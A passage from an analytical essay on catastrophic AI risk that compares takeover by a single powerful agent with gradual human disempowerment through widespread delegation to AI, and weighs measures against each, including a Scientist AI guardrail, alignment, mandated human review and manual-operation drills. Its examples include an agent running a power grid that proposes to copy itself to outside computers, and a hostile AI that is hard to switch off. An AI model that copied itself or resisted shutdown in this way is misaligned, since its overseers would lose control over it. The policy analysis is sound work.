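| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against people's | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The last two rows are not estimates for the strong-agent and many-systems routes, though they look like them. "Competitive dynamics" meant a race among AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, which could include strong agents. The closest match to the many-systems route was "loss of human agency and autonomy", which covers people delegating key decisions to AI. That risk was not among the five most severe, but its chance of catastrophe, like that of every other risk, stayed at 5% or more even with pragmatic efforts.

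"Catastrophic" also included outcomes much less severe than disempowerment, such as more than a million deaths or a financial loss of over $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. If those risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues warn against this kind of inference, because they didn't ask the experts for a joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

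Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Experts may instead underestimate slow risks. Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts could more easily picture a security disaster becoming catastrophic than a gradual social change. Overreliance on AI ranked 20th for severity, but 8th when everyone on the panel picked the three risks that concerned them most. Five years is also short for a process that might take thirty. The study is therefore more useful as evidence that experts take several kinds of AI risk seriously than as a source of numbers for the probability rule.

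### Safeguards that miss the second route

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive AI. Scientists might never manage to build extremely powerful AI, or humanity might ban it. If people build it, its goals might keep it from destroying them, or they might reliably detect and disable any AI that wanted to. The paper compares these safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and a disaster gets through only if the holes in all four line up.

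Suppose each of the four slices independently stops half of all disasters. About 6% (0.5⁴) would then get through. But the last two slices stop AI systems that have destructive goals, and the many-systems route doesn't involve any. Only the first two slices apply to that route, so 25% of its disasters would get through. Much of the safety work that protects people from a strong agent could therefore leave the risk from the many-systems route unchanged.

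Whether the many-systems route counts as a failure depends on what one is trying to prevent. Cappelen and his co-authors count it as a failure to survive if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but not if AI has political control and still leaves people a good deal of autonomy in their personal lives. Some comfortable versions of the many-systems route might therefore qualify as survival.

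### AI that predicts but doesn't act

One response to the strong-agent route is to stop building agents. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without pursuing goals. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use them to answer questions, giving probabilities that reflect how uncertain the theories are.

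Such a system might still influence events through its answers. An election forecast, for example, could come true by changing how people vote. To prevent the system from learning to exploit this, researchers would train it towards a fixed target that doesn't depend on its effects. Users could also ask it what would happen in a world where it didn't exist. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its training problem has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to it.

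They want scientists to use it for research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. Suppose an agent running a power grid proposes to copy itself to outside computers. If the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of serious harm and people have set the limit at 1%, it blocks the action.

The same guardrail would do little in the bank's case. When a loan officer retires and the bank's software proposes not to replace her, the chance that this one decision will cause a catastrophe is practically zero, so the guardrail allows it. It also allows thousands of similar decisions at other banks, until nobody is left who can judge a loan. A regulator could ask the Scientist AI a better question, such as whether people will still be able to take lending back in ten years. An honest answer would be a valuable warning, but a bank that acted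 on it while its competitors didn't would still lose business.

The bank's lending program only predicted who would repay and took no actions, but the officers still lost their skill. A far better predictor, able to answer almost any question, would give people reason to stop using their own judgement in many more fields.

Limiting agency would still help people keep the jobs that involve planning and carrying things out, and with them some influence, because AI that only answers questions can't run a hospital project for five years. This protection lasts only if nearly everyone accepts the limit, since a firm that used agents could undercut one that didn't. Bengio and colleagues recognise that competition makes developers less careful, and they propose the guardrail partly because people may build powerful agents despite the danger.

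### Whether it is enough to align every system

Dung's premise 3 is that somebody will build misaligned AI. If every AI system tried to do what its designers wanted, that premise would be false and premise 4 would have nothing to apply to. Kulveit and co-authors think that aligning each system wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment. In a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, they attribute the risk to interactions between several parts of society, each moving away from human control. Davidson disagrees because he expects leaders with truthful AI advisers to see the danger and respond.

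The example of the two banks supports Kulveit's point that aligning each program with its owner can't fix a conflict between the owners. Each program does exactly what its bank's board wants, yet both banks end up worse off than if they had kept human review. Davidson could reply that good advisers would tell both boards to ask for a regulation. This disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has seen how governments behave with advisers that good.

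Better alignment might even speed up delegation, because people are more willing to hand decisions to software that doesn't lie or ignore instructions. Suppose it cuts the strong-agent risk from 10% to 5% but raises the many-systems risk from 8% to 12%. If the two risks are independent, the total falls only from 17.2% to 16.4%. Nobody has measured this effect, but an estimate of how much alignment reduces the total risk should allow for it.

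*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that alignment could replace the danger of a takeover by AI with the danger of a takeover by whoever controls it. A fully aligned AI pursues human goals, but plausibly no human is trustworthy enough to have the power it would give them.

### Measures against delegation and competition

According to Chin and colleagues, Kulveit and co-authors propose estimating how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, and strengthening people's influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the gradual route as a chain in which AI with general abilities displaces human labour and people then lose their autonomy. The same general abilities make AI useful, so according to the paper, much of the prevention is likely to come later in the chain, through managing how society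 adopts AI and meeting people's needs. Meeting needs is the easier of the two, but it wouldn't by itself give people a say.

Saeri and colleagues likewise argue that technical safeguards on AI models can't solve structural problems, which call for competition policy, labour protections and changes in how people govern AI. This is their own interpretation, because they didn't ask the expert panel which measures would work.

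The panel did rate who is responsible for reducing each risk. For most risks, it gave the highest ratings to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Developers are an obvious place to start if the risk comes from a strong agent, since only a few companies could build one. But delegation happens in thousands of banks, courts and ministries, none of which does much harm alone. Saeri and colleagues warn that sharing responsibility among many parties can leave nobody responsible. Of the groups on the panel's list, only governments could bind all of those parties.

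The table compares the main proposals. Its entries are judgements based on how each route works, since nobody has tested these measures against disempowerment itself.

| Measure | Against a strong agent | Against many weak systems |
|---|---|---|
| AI that predicts but doesn't act | Strong if nearly everyone uses it | Partial: people keep managing, but may stop judging for themselves |
| Aligning every system | Strong | Disputed, and may encourage delegation |
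| Guardrails that check each action | Useful | Weak, because each step looks harmless |
| Taxes on automation, or mandatory human review | Some: leaves an AI less to seize | Strong if it binds every competitor |
| Keeping people able to run essential services | Useful: people can afford to switch the AI off | Strong |
| Slower development by agreement | Useful: more time for safety research | Useful: more time while governments still need people |

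### Choosing between measures

Accepting the equivocation objection leaves a substantial total risk, but it affects which of these measures deserves priority. Suppose a government can fund only one of three programmes. The first halves the strong-agent risk, the second halves the many-systems risk, and the third lowers each risk by 30%. The table shows the total risk remaining if the routes are independent.

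| Programme | Before the objection (10% and 8%) | After it (4% and 8%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 11.7% |
| Halve the strong-agent risk | 12.6% | 9.8% |
| Halve the many-systems risk | 13.6% | 7.8% |
| Lower both by 30% | 12.2% | 8.2% |

With the original numbers, the third programme is best, although it reduces each risk less than a programme aimed at that risk alone would. If the objection succeeds, work on delegation and competition comes out slightly ahead. The third programme is never far behind, which helps a government that can't tell whether the objection is right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* makes the related point that blocking one path lowers the risk from that path, but any conclusion about the total risk has to account for the alternatives and the weaknesses they share.

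People's inability to run essential services without AI is a weakness of this kind. It makes a hostile system harder to switch off and means that even an obedient one can't be replaced. A country could require its power companies to keep enough trained engineers to run the grid by hand, and to demonstrate this for a day each year. The drill would also show which skills had been lost while someone could still teach them. It would be expensive, and being able to run the grid by hand wouldn't remove an AI that had copied itself elsewhere, so this can't replace work on alignment.

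International agreement also helps on both routes, but they require different amounts of it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* points out that even if one country regulates AI with dangerous capabilities, countries that don't could still put the world at risk. A ban on strongly agentic AI therefore needs almost every country capable of building it to comply. One commenter on AI Impacts' list suggests that AI inspectors whose design is public could check weapons laboratories and report only treaty violations, which might make such a ban easier to enforce without exposing military secrets. The many-systems route needs less agreement, because a few countries that kept practising the work could later teach the rest.
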